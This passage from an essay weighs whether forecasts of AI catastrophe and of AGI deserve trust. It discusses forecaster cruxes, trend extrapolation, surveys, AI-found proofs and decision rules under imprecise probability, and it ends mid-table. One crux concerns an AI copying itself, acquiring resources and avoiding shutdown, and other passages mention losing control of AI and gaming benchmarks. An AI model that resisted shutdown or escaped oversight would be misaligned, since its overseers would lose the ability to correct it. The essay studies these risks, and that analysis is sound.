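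This system does not penalise mistakes that everybody shares, and it can penalise someone for knowing more than the others. If a forecaster finds an important article in an obscure language and doubts that the other team will see it, she earns more by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues answer that large teams will seldom miss anything: if each of fifty people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the probability that all of them miss it is 0.5%. This answer is good for a published article but less convincing for a new argument about AI that most people find implausible when they first hear it. After the COVID-19 exercise, seven of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey admitted that they had sometimes reported forecasts that differed from their exact beliefs, though usually not by much.

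Reciprocal scoring can therefore motivate people to work hard on a question that nobody will be able to score, and it can show what a careful group would conclude. But researchers can check whether such conclusions are true only on questions whose answers become known.

### Questions that ought to change minds

The other substitute is an event that will be settled soon and that both sides agree is relevant to the distant one. The Forecasting Research Institute looked for such events, which it calls *cruxes*, in its 2023 project with the two opposed groups, one worried about AI and one sceptical. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The institute asked about an existential catastrophe caused by AI before 2100, which it defined as extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. By the end of the project, the worried group's median had fallen to 20% and the sceptics' had risen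 slightly to 0.12%. The debate accounted for little of even this small change. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had become more attentive to the danger.

If these two groups waited until 2100, survival would favour the sceptics by only 0.9988/0.80, or 1.25 to 1. A good crux could provide stronger evidence, but people can't expect it to raise or lower their estimates on average. A person's credence today has to equal the average of the credences she would have after each possible answer, weighted by how likely she thinks each answer is. The Forecasting Research Institute gives the example of a worried participant at 25%. She sees a 20% chance of a reassuring event that would lower her estimate to 6.2%, and an 80% chance that it won't happen, which would raise her estimate to 29.7%. The most likely result is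 therefore a small increase, though the weighted average is still 25%.

The best question for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute estimated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical worried participant and a typical sceptic from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. In the interview that Rodriguez and Harris published, Karger said that the sceptics thought such a finding had roughly a 1% chance of happening and that it would raise their estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 1%, which is still far below the other group's estimate.

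Resolving several cruxes might close more of the gap, but nobody knows how much, because the answers are probably related. The estimates also depend on people correctly predicting how they would react to new evidence. Some promising questions are partly circular. For example, both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers had changed their minds by 2030, but that helps only if those peers have had better evidence.

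Neither group expected to learn much about extinction from ordinary progress in AI's abilities or from its near-term effects on the economy. This weakens the case for doubting the superforecasters because they forecast the Olympiad poorly. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, and the worried group gave 88%. A sceptic who expects such systems this century can be surprised by how soon they arrive without changing her mind about whether they will kill everyone.

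The groups did disagree about something observable before 2100. The institute asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The worried group's median answer was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. If this happens by mid-century, the sceptics will have been badly wrong about the pace of events, though not necessarily about extinction, because humans might survive and even prosper. If nothing like it has happened by 2080, the worried group will have to explain why the danger they expected has not arrived.

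## Is a probability for AGI in the same position?

The worried and sceptical groups in the 2023 project almost agreed about AI's abilities, although their median probabilities for an AI catastrophe differed more than a hundredfold. The worried group gave an 88% chance that AI would surpass people in nearly all economically relevant intellectual work by 2100, and the sceptical group gave 90%. The prize entrant dismissed dates for AGI and probabilities for the end of civilisation as the same kind of prophecy. Both groups could be wrong, but their agreement is a reason to examine what AGI forecasts are based on before rejecting them along with estimates of catastrophe.

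### Forecasting from effort alone

The method that uses the least evidence ignores everything that AI can do. In 2021 Tom Davidson, an analyst at Open Philanthropy, imagined someone who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began. Each year she hears only how much effort researchers are putting in and that they have not yet built AGI. Davidson asked what probability she should give to AGI by a certain date. He defined AGI as one or more programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He described his answers as reasonable degrees of belief, not objective chances.

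The simplest calculation uses the same uniform prior that gave a 47% probability of nuclear use. After 64 years without AGI, the probability of another year without it is 65/66, and the probability of sixteen such years in a row is 65/81, or about 80%. The probability of AGI by 2036 is therefore about 20%.

Davidson rejected this result because the same rule, applied in 1956, would have given AGI a 50% probability in the first year of research and 91% within ten years. He therefore replaced the 50% with a much smaller *first-trial probability*. If it is 1 in 300, the probability for the next year after n years of failure is 1/(300 + n), and the probability of AGI by 2036 is only 4%. Failure is weak evidence under this rule, lowering the yearly probability only from 1 in 364 at the start of 2020 to 1 in 371 at the start of 2027, so anyone who arrives at a very low figure must have believed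 from the outset that AGI would take many centuries.

Davidson chose 1 in 300 by comparing AGI with earlier ambitions. An appendix, *Don't rule out AGI in the first 100 years of trying*, lists achievements such as going from no powered flight in 1900 to the Moon landing in 1969, and from the first commercial steam engine in 1712 to steam supplying most of America's power by 1860. These achievements took 78 years on average, which would suggest a first-trial probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 50. But Davidson had picked them because they succeeded, and AGI may be harder than any of them, so he used a lower figure. A first-trial probability of 1 in 300 gives a 25% probability of success within a century of trying, compared with 50% for 1 in 100 and 9% for 1 in 1,000.

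Counting calendar years treats 1960, when a handful of people worked on AI, like 2020, when many thousands did. Davidson also counted researchers' working years, which raised the 4% to 8%, and growth in computing power, which raised it to 15%. He gave each of the three versions a weight of 30% and kept 10% for the possibility that AGI can't be built, and he said he set these weights by intuition. The weighted average is about 8%, which was his central estimate for 2036. His central estimate for 2100 was 20%, with a plausible range from 5% to 35%.

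In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky used these figures to decide how strong other evidence had to be. He reasoned that success in the next few decades would be unlikely if people had tried and failed for thousands of years, but they had been trying for only about 65 years. With other evidence included, he estimated a more than 10% chance of AI that could automate the work of advancing science by 2036, and about a two-thirds chance by 2100.

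Davidson's method resembles De Morgan's urn because it gives a probability to an invention without describing it. But it leaves out so much evidence that his isolated observer would reach the same figure in 2026 whether AI systems could barely play draughts or were writing most of the world's software.

### Extending the line

Other forecasters extend the trend in what AI can do. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), an early survey of AI researchers, acknowledges that individual breakthroughs are unpredictable but notes that progress in computer hardware, genomics and solar energy has been "impressively regular" over longer periods. Even if nobody knows which idea will make the next solar panel cheaper, thousands of engineers are looking for one, and so far some of them have usually succeeded. Popper's warning still applies, because the trend in AI depends on companies continuing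 to find the money, electricity and chips.

The testing organisation METR measures a much-watched trend called the *time horizon*, which is the length of software task, in hours of expert work, that a model completes at a given success rate. The longest time horizon of any model at 80% success was 1.5 hours on 20 April 2026, when the LEAP panel began its eighth survey. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's model Mythos.

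Suppose the horizon doubles every six months from there. It would reach a month of work in early 2029, and a forty-year career of about 80,000 hours in late 2033. If it doubles once a year, the dates become early 2032 and early 2041. The dates therefore depend heavily on the doubling speed, and less than one might expect on which threshold is chosen. Neither calculation shows that success at software tasks, which a computer can often check, will carry over to managing a hospital or arguing a case in court. The panel's experts give much later dates for AGI, so they evidently doubt that it will carry over or expect the trend to slow.

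### What the panel means by AGI

The same survey asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

- In every occupation that is mainly non-physical, it outperforms a professional at the 90th percentile, judged by 2025 standards, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks.
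- Running it costs no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% probability of AGI by 2100. Assuming it happens, the median date was 2050, with a 25% probability by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The median superforecaster also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047. If we treat the experts' medians as one person's beliefs, the probability of AGI is about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with a 20% chance of no AGI this century. The experts' figure for 2100 is four times Davidson's, which gives a rough idea of how much they learn from AI's actual performance.

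The expected date of AGI has moved earlier by more than a decade since a survey published in 2018 gave 2061. A 2023 survey gave a median of 2047, and the panel gives 2050. Both dates were 24 years ahead when given. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, notes an old tendency to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, and leaves open whether recent surveys continue it. But if researchers were merely repeating "about 25 years", the expected date would have moved later.

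The medians also leave out a good deal of uncertainty. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that, across all the panel's early questions, the variation in forecasts came about equally from each expert's own uncertainty and from disagreement between experts.

### How the forecasts for 2025 turned out

We can check trend-watchers' forecasts every year. Epoch AI, a research group, and two other organisations graded 421 people's forecasts of AI progress during 2025. Half of the forecasters expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2030, so the group was unusually confident about rapid progress.

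| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research, where an expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
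| Americans who call technology the country's most important problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The forecasters did well on the benchmarks, apart from Cybench. Their FrontierMath forecast is a little less impressive than it looks, because a new OpenAI model raised the best score to 24% around the time of the survey. They were much worse at predicting AI's effects outside the benchmarks, expecting about half the revenue that the companies reached and three times the actual level of public concern.

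They also gave probabilities that OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its own models in several areas. OpenAI raised it in three, for which the median forecasts were 60%, 65% and 30%. The average Brier score for those forecasts is about 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time, though three cases are too few to conclude much.

People who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted benchmark scores about as well as people who expected them later. People can agree about next year's scores and still disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive, because they often disagree about how much the scores reveal about progress towards it. A good record on benchmarks therefore supports the trend lines but doesn't show which AGI date to believe. Participants in the 2022 tournament had done worse even on benchmarks, where they underestimated AI's progress.

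### Can a computer create knowledge?

The entrant also had a reason specific to AGI for rejecting the forecasts. In 2022 the entrant wrote that computers only apply knowledge people have already created, and that nobody could program an AGI before understanding creativity. If that was right, extending the trend line to forecast AGI was pointless, because further progress of the same kind would only produce better tools.

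In the autumn of 2026, AI systems proved results that no person had proved. In September, OpenAI released a proof that settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 6 October it released more than 370 further results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to approximate the best solutions to many practical problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years. She called the proof "alien craziness" and wrote that it "invents a completely new bizarre code".

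On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, a statement from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, was the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the statement and the proof as correct. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports a separate check of all 175,187 files, which found no errors.

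Three days after Alpöge's announcement, Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the question whether P equals NP. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the two proofs establish bounds of different strengths. Nobody could have predicted the content of either proof. But two rival companies proved the same theorem at nearly the same time, which suggests that the timing depended on how capable their systems had become rather than on a single insight that could not have been repeated.

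The claim that computers create no new knowledge is therefore false, at least in the ordinary sense of the words. The entrant had excluded abstract mathematics because it doesn't have to refer to the physical world. A follower of Deutsch can't easily use that exemption, because Deutsch maintained in Naval's interview *Deutsch Files III* that people create knowledge in mathematics the same way as in physics or psychology, and that only the subject matter differs.

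Another reply is that people did the creative part. Gary Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months, and concludes that AGI has not arrived. He has a point about that proof, but months of guidance can't explain most of OpenAI's October results, which came from a single prompt, according to Quanta Magazine reporting summarised by Leo Torres (2026) in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

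Silvia De Toffoli and Eamon Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has to give people insight, which 17 million lines of code do not. It is reasonable to want insight from mathematics, and Deutsch also values explanations above bare results. However, we now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true, which nobody knew in October, and Rubinstein has already used AI systems to write a 265-page working guide to the proof.

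### Why Deutsch would still say no

Deutsch's own test for AGI concerns who chose the problem. In The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he says human thinking is mainly about "choosing motivations", not turning other people's motivations into actions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked him about a future model that solved quantum gravity and could explain why it chose that problem and how it solved it. Deutsch agreed that this would convince him.

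He accepted that test before the autumn 2026 results, which don't meet it. Alpöge chose the Riemann hypothesis, and OpenAI's staff wrote the prompts. VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) lists a candidate framework for quantising gravity among November's AI-assisted results, but a candidate framework is not a solution, and the article also notes that people still set the agenda.

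In *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, Olle Häggström (2026) describes a colleague who said, within a week of the proof, that AI can't be truly creative because it has never posed a question as good as Riemann's. Häggström calls this moving the goalposts. That may be a fair criticism of the colleague, but it doesn't apply to Deutsch, who stated his criterion before the proof.

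Clifford Siskin, in *Knowledge Creation and its Risks*, summarises an undated talk in which Deutsch held that progress in AI is not progress in AGI, and that AGI is inevitable but very hard and shows no sign of being imminent. If so, no benchmark measures the distance to AGI, no earlier technology resembles it, and it requires an idea that nobody has had. A date for AGI in that sense is in nearly the same position as the date of a catastrophe. Even so, someone who thinks AGI is inevitable but not imminent is giving it a probability close to zero for next year and close to one for the very long run, so the probability has to pass 50% at some point in between, even if he declines to guess when.

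The panel's definition requires none of this. A system could outperform lawyers, accountants and programmers at nine-tenths of their tasks without choosing its own purposes. It could still be dangerous, because someone else could give it a purpose. The panel's definition is therefore more useful for estimating the probability of catastrophe, and the comparison below uses it.

### Nobody foresaw the proof, but some gave it odds

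The Riemann proof is also a small test of whether forecasters can put useful odds on a discovery. The relevant measure is the probability they gave to somebody finding a proof, since they could not have known how it would go.

Most forecasters gave this too low a probability. In November 2025, the median date for a solution among 21 forecasters on the website Metaculus was December 2059. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, any Millennium Prize Problem. Their median probabilities were 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Some who gave low figures argued that such problems need deep conceptual breakthroughs, which was essentially the entrant's argument. Others were thinking of the prize rules, which require at least two years between publication and an award, so their answers are weaker evidence of what they expected of AI.

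The experts disagreed widely, though. A quarter gave a probability of at least 50% by 2030, and another quarter gave 10% or less. If we read the question as about the mathematics and not the award, the outcome favours the first group's forecasts over the second's by at least 5 to 1. That is far better evidence than surviving to 2100 could provide about the risk of extinction, and it arrived in about a year.

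There had been some warning, because Anthropic had reported that Claude improved a related result in an earlier, unsuccessful attempt on the hypothesis. Mathematicians had shown that at least 41.6% of the zeros of the zeta function behave as Riemann expected, and Claude raised that minimum to 67.2%. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that someone at a dinner the evening before the announcement asked him whether an AI proof was still several years away. He replied that nobody should be sure of such things any more.

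### Signs, precedents and scores

AGI, as the panel defines it, should give many such signs before it arrives. Systems will master some occupations before others, and forecasters can revise their dates as that happens. Hardly anyone treats an AI system's passing an examination as evidence that AGI is further away. A catastrophe has precursors too, such as the Cuban Missile Crisis or an accident with a dangerous virus, but they are much harder to interpret. A near miss may be evidence that the world is fragile, or that its safeguards work. It may also frighten people into improving those safeguards, which would make the next crisis less dangerous.

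The signs show AI's progress so far, but nobody knows how much more is needed to reach AGI. Andrew Wiles knew his field extremely well and still misjudged how close he was to a proof.

Past cases also help AGI forecasters somewhat more than they help catastrophe forecasters. Davidson's list of inventions is short and biased towards successes, but it contains finished attempts at difficult things. There is no such list of global civilisations that have ended. The estimates reflect this difference. Davidson's low and high estimates for 2100, 5% and 35%, differ by a factor of seven, whereas two teams' estimates for a pandemic starting in a laboratory differed by a factor of more than ten million.

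Some of that contrast comes from arithmetic rather than knowledge. A probability of 80% can be too low by a factor of at most 1.25, because it can't exceed 100%, while a probability of 0.1% could be too low by a factor of a thousand. So an estimate near the middle of the scale looks steadier when people compare ratios, even if it is a guess. A forecaster with no evidence could also say about 50% for AGI and rarely look foolish, which is a reason to give the yearly scores more weight than the agreement on 80%.

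The panel's vote is a workable way to check whether AGI has arrived, provided the panel still exists and humanity survives. Suppose one person gives 80% to AGI before 2100 and another gives Davidson's 20%. If AGI arrives by then, the result favours the first by 4 to 1, and if it doesn't, it favours the second by the same ratio. Survival to 2100 would favour the superforecasters' view of extinction over the experts' by only 1.05 to 1. One result still can't show that 80% was exactly right, and the vote can go wrong because panellists may argue over what counts as an economically useful task or change their idea of AGI as systems improve.

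### Which way do new ideas push?

The entrant's comparison is strongest on the point that both outcomes depend on ideas nobody has had yet. AGI may require one or more new ways of building AI systems, though it may also require fewer than Deutsch thinks. Some of the panellists who doubted that AI would solve a Millennium problem wrote that it would take entirely new architectures, but systems of the existing kind solved one soon afterwards.

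But new ideas affect AGI and catastrophe differently. Several of the richest companies in the world are trying to build AGI, so most new ideas in their field will bring it closer. Like Kasparov's spectator, a forecaster of AGI knows what the developers are trying to do. Almost nobody is trying to end civilisation, and many people are trying to protect it, but a discovery can add to the danger whatever its author intended. A forecaster who knew how many important discoveries people would make by 2100 still wouldn't know whether to raise or lower the probability of catastrophe.

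The contrast isn't perfect, because new ideas can also delay AGI, and they need not be technical. An unforeseen political movement could turn people against AI, as one did against nuclear energy. A forecaster can allow for that possibility, as Davidson allowed for AGI being impossible, but can only guess how likely it is.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Forecasts of catastrophe can affect the outcome they predict, because they are addressed to people who can act on them, and many forecasters hope those people will. An asteroid's path, by contrast, doesn't depend on what astronomers publish unless somebody decides to deflect it.

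Suppose the risk is 10% if nobody reacts, and governments remove a twentieth of that risk for each percentage point in a published forecast. If an analyst publishes 10%, governments halve the risk to 5%. If she publishes 5%, they remove only a quarter of it, leaving 7.5%. Her forecast matches the remaining risk only if she publishes about 6.7%, which leads governments to remove a third. A published forecast can therefore be consistent with the reaction it causes, but only if the forecaster can predict that reaction, and nobody has a rule as precise as this one. Three of the worried participants in the 2023 project lowered their estimates because of this kind of reaction.

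AGI forecasts also change events, but not always in the same direction. A company that persuades investors that AGI is ten years away may raise the money to build it in eight. A government that believes the same forecast may delay AGI by restricting chip sales. Warnings of catastrophe, in contrast, mostly prompt people to reduce the danger. An estimate that ignores this will tend to be too high, though a badly designed response, such as a race to build weapons first, could increase the danger. AGI forecasts and tests can also distort the signs that forecasters rely on. Epoch AI mentions that some people at AI companies have the job of raising scores on SWE-bench Verified, which makes the score a poorer measure of general ability.

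### How one estimate enters the other

The two probabilities also belong to a single sum. Either AGI arrives before 2100 or it doesn't, so, with every term referring to events before 2100,

P(catastrophe) = P(AGI) × P(catastrophe given AGI) + P(no AGI) × P(catastrophe given no AGI).

The table gives the first product for several values.

| P(catastrophe given AGI) | P(AGI) = 60% | P(AGI) = 80% | P(AGI) = 95% |
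|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| 5% | 3% | 4% | 4.8% |
| 25% | 15% | 20% | 23.8% |

Raising P(AGI) from 60% to 95%, a range that covers a great deal of disagreement about AI, multiplies the product of P(AGI) and the conditional risk by only 1.6. With P(AGI) at 80%, raising the conditional risk from 0.5% to 25% multiplies the product by 50, from 0.4% to 20%.

Informed people do disagree that much about the conditional risk. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart asked AI researchers how likely advanced AI was to end in human extinction or something equally bad. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of them put the chance at 10% or more. A benchmark can't settle this, because the disagreement is more about what such systems would do and whether people could control them than about how capable they would be.

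The second product can be larger than the first. If the risk without AGI is 3%, a 20% chance of no AGI adds 0.6 percentage points, while the first product adds only 0.4 when the conditional risk is 0.5%. The risk given AGI also covers catastrophes from every cause, including those that AGI might help to prevent. Suppose the risk is 2% if AGI arrives and 6% if it doesn't. Raising P(AGI) from 60% to 95% would then lower the total from 3.6% to 2.2%. If the two risks were equal, P(AGI) would make no difference. So a higher probability of AGI raises the estimated total only for someone who already thinks that the risk is greater with AGI than without it.

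The terms also depend on timing, because AGI in 2030 would leave less time to learn how to control it than AGI in 2080. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky's view that the methods behind the proof should make AI very good at anything that people can definitely test, including making better AI. If Yudkowsky is right, the proof is a reason to expect AGI sooner. It may also be a reason to raise the conditional risk, because no program can check whether an AI system is safe the way Lean checks a proof. How much to raise it depends on how hard such systems are to control, and the proof isn't evidence about that.

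The worried and sceptical groups' figures show how little a better AGI forecast would help with the rest of the estimate. The groups gave highly capable AI systems an 88% and a 90% chance, respectively, of arriving this century. If only systems that capable could cause an AI catastrophe, the worried group's 20% estimate implies a risk of about 23% if they arrive, and the sceptics' 0.12% implies about 0.13%, roughly 170 times lower. If both groups learned only that such systems were certain to arrive this century, their estimates would rise to those figures and the gap between them would widen slightly.

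## Should an unreliable probability guide decisions?

Governments have to make rules for AI while informed people's estimates of the danger differ more than a hundredfold. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should leave these estimates out of their decisions. They don't object to researchers forecasting extinction or to companies using the forecasts. But they argue that a democratic government that restricts people's freedom has to give them reasons, and that a percentage counts as a reason only if its author can explain it. If somebody announced an 80% probability that aliens would land within ten years, readers would first ask for the evidence.

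A forecaster could explain a percentage by pointing to similar cases, as a motor insurer does. An insurer's estimate might vary by a fifth depending on which drivers it counts as similar, but that is accurate enough for setting premiums. For human extinction caused by AI, people have suggested comparisons with the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these is evidence about whether people will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

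A forecaster could instead rely on a theory. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts the probability of catching a burglar that night at exactly two-thirds, because he has deduced that the man is searching six busts of Napoleon for a hidden jewel. Asteroid researchers have a theory that is nearly as good. They extrapolate from thousands of small impacts to the rate of large ones, and use data from nuclear tests to estimate how large an impact it would take to darken the sky and ruin harvests. Some analysts have tried to do the same for AGI by assuming that it needs about as much computation as a human brain. That assumption is much less certain, and it doesn't help predict whether people would stay in control.

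Without similar cases or a theory, forecasters have only personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". They argue that a good track record can't make up for this. Someone who is good at forecasting elections may be bad at forecasting extinction, and it is hard to tell from ordinary scores whether a forecaster exaggerates rare dangers. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability and another who gives the same probabilities but never goes below 1%. The second would overstate a one-in-a-million risk ten thousandfold. Yet it would take about a hundred million forecasts under the logarithmic score, or a trillion under the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the first would score better.

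Much of that difficulty comes from the example's setup, in which the two forecasters answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1. If both answered the same questions, and the true probabilities were spread evenly below 1%, about a thousand questions would be enough under the logarithmic score. Simple counting can also expose gross exaggeration. Someone who gives 1% to each of 300 unrelated disasters should expect about three to happen, and give only a 5% chance to none happening. We could therefore test forecasters on rare events such as dam failures and coups, though success with those would be weak evidence of skill at forecasting extinction.

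Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) that a cost-benefit analysis also needs estimates of each policy's effects, and that even the direction of these effects is uncertain. For example, they think limiting powerful AI to a few companies could make a catastrophe more likely, because many systems would share the same weaknesses.

Their position is compatible with rapid progress in AI. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly, but they also expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit how fast AI transforms society. They want several kinds of defence against its risks and regard *resilience*, society's capacity to absorb harm and recover, as the most neglected.

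### Replies from forecasters

A product manager at the forecasting website Metaculus replied to the 2024 essay that people who avoid numbers still make forecasts, only vaguer ones. Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and recommend policies that suit "a range of possible estimates". The manager asks how much the risk would increase and what the range is. Both questions are fair, because a government can't tell whether a policy suits the range without knowing roughly where the range ends.

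One example in the reply shows the value of numbers, partly by accident. A sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at about one in a million. She also sees a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the American power grid for a day, which would raise her estimate to one in a thousand. These figures are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand implies a risk of at least 1 in 100,000, ten times her stated figure. Nobody could have found this mistake if she had called the risk "negligible" and the attack "very unlikely".

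The reply also points to the months before Russia invaded Ukraine. Metaculus forecasters put the probability of an invasion at 34% in mid-December 2021, 45% in late January and 70% on 11 February, while several publications were still predicting no invasion. Russia invaded on 24 February. A diplomat could have used those forecasts. But unlike anyone forecasting extinction by 2100, the forecasters could follow troop movements, and their question would be settled within about a year.

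A more serious objection is that Narayanan and Kapoor's criticism applies equally to low estimates. In his essay *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes people who argue that nobody has any idea what AI will do, so it will be fine. Someone that uncertain should be less confident of both safety and disaster.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't quite commit this fallacy, since they want governments to prepare for harm. But they say that if any figures from the 2022 tournament deserve trust, the superforecasters' lower ones do. Results published a year later showed that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on short-range questions, which removes much of the reason for that preference.

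They also place the burden of proof on people who want to restrict others' freedom. That is a reasonable principle for a democracy, but it has no bearing on how large the risk is, and it doesn't support their claim that restrictions would make the danger worse. A reader who commented on the essay objected that in making this claim they, too, are confident about something they consider too uncertain to forecast.

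### "We simply do not know"

The economist Frank Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, used "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they can't. John Maynard Keynes made a similar distinction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* quotes his view, also from 1921, that some arguments have probabilities nobody can express as a number.

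Keynes (1937) wrote in *The General Theory of Employment* that roulette was not uncertain in his sense, and that the weather was only moderately so. But he wrote that "we simply do not know" about the prospect of a European war (which began two and a half years later), the price of copper twenty years later, or the obsolescence of a new invention, and he saw no scientific basis for giving any of them a probability.

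People who quote that sentence against forecasters should also quote the next one, in which Keynes says that people have to act anyway, and so behave exactly as they would if they had multiplied each possible advantage by its probability. He was describing the forced bettor's position, and he did not think that admitting ignorance removes the need to bet.

He also said that people cope by assuming the future will resemble the present more than experience warrants, trusting that current prices already reflect what is coming, and copying one another. Forecasters can copy one another too. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that if a later tournament pays people to predict others' forecasts, the 2022 tournament's published medians are an obvious answer to copy.

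### A range instead of a number

An *imprecise probability*, which is a set or range of probabilities, is an option between a single figure and no figure. Vallinder explains its appeal in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia* with two urns of a hundred marbles each. One holds fifty black marbles and fifty white, and the other holds black and white marbles in unknown proportions. Someone who has to give a single number will probably say 50% for drawing black from either urn, although she knows much more about the first. With imprecise probabilities, she can give 50% for the first and the whole range from 0% to 100% for the second.

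The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* describes a common way to picture this, as a committee in one person's head. Each member has exact probabilities, and the person holds a definite opinion only where all the members agree. She can refuse both sides of a bet on the second urn, which someone with an exact probability has no reason to do.

However, evidence may never narrow the committee's range of estimates. Suppose its members' estimates of the risk of catastrophe cover everything from 0% to 100%. Bayes's rule multiplies each member's odds by the same factor, so the members at 0% and 100% stay where they are. The others change their estimates, but together the members still cover the whole range. Philosophers call this *belief inertia*.

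A narrower range does move with evidence. Suppose it runs from 0.1% to 10%, and something happens that is 20 times as likely if a catastrophe is coming as if it isn't. The range then becomes roughly 2% to 69%. Both ends have risen, but in one important sense the range is as wide as before, because the highest odds are still 111 times the lowest.

Vallinder argues that the problem is very general. Anyone who admits every opinion compatible with the evidence will start with enormous probability ranges for almost everything, and will learn almost nothing. To avoid this, they have to exclude some opinions that the evidence allows, and the choice of which to exclude is partly personal. A range was supposed to be better than a single number because it didn't go beyond the evidence, and these exclusions remove much of that advantage.

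Bradley (2022), in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist*, replies that a large class of imprecise credences do not suffer from inertia. A coin of unknown bias shows how this might work. Suppose we admit only committee members whose starting opinions carry as much weight as two flips. Before the first flip, their probabilities for heads cover nearly everything from 0% to 100%. After 100 flips and 50 heads, they run only from 49% to 51%. If the starting opinions carried as much weight as twenty flips, the range would still be 42% to 58%. The choice of weight therefore matters, but less with every flip. But we can't repeat the century, so a wide range for the risk by 2100 is likely to stay wide.

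### One programme and three rules

A wide range can still be enough to make a decision. Suppose a programme costs $40 billion and removes a tenth of the risk that everyone dies before 2100. Spent on health care instead, the money would save eight million lives at $5,000 each. If the risk is *p* and we count only the eight billion people now alive, the programme saves on average

10% × *p* × 8 billion = 800 million × *p* lives.

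It breaks even when this equals eight million, at *p* = 1%. Suppose an analyst can only narrow the risk to between 0.1% and 10%.

If she goes by *expected value*, her choice depends on which end of her range she uses. At 10%, the programme saves 80 million lives on average, ten times as many as health care would. At 0.1%, it saves 800,000, a tenth as many as health care would. Choosing the middle of the range doesn't help much, because the result depends on how she calculates it. The ordinary average is about 5%, which favours the programme. The geometric mean, which is ten times the low end and a tenth of the high end, is 1%, at which both options save the same number of lives on average.

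A *worst-case* rule judges each choice at the probability that makes it look worst, which here is 10% for both. At that probability, doing nothing leads to 800 million deaths on average. The programme lowers that to 720 million, but eight million more people die because the money didn't go to health care, for a total of 728 million. The programme is therefore the better choice under this rule, but the rule always uses the top of the range, so whoever sets the upper limit in effect makes the decision.

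A strict rule of *robustness* permits an option only if it does at least as well as the alternative at every probability in the range. The programme does worse than doing nothing if the probability is 0.1% but better if it is 10%, so neither option satisfies the rule.

The three rules agree when the price is low enough or high enough. The table shows how many more or fewer lives the programme saves than health care would, assuming that health care can always save lives at $5,000 each.

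| Cost | Break-even risk | Difference at 0.1% | Difference at 10% | Decision |
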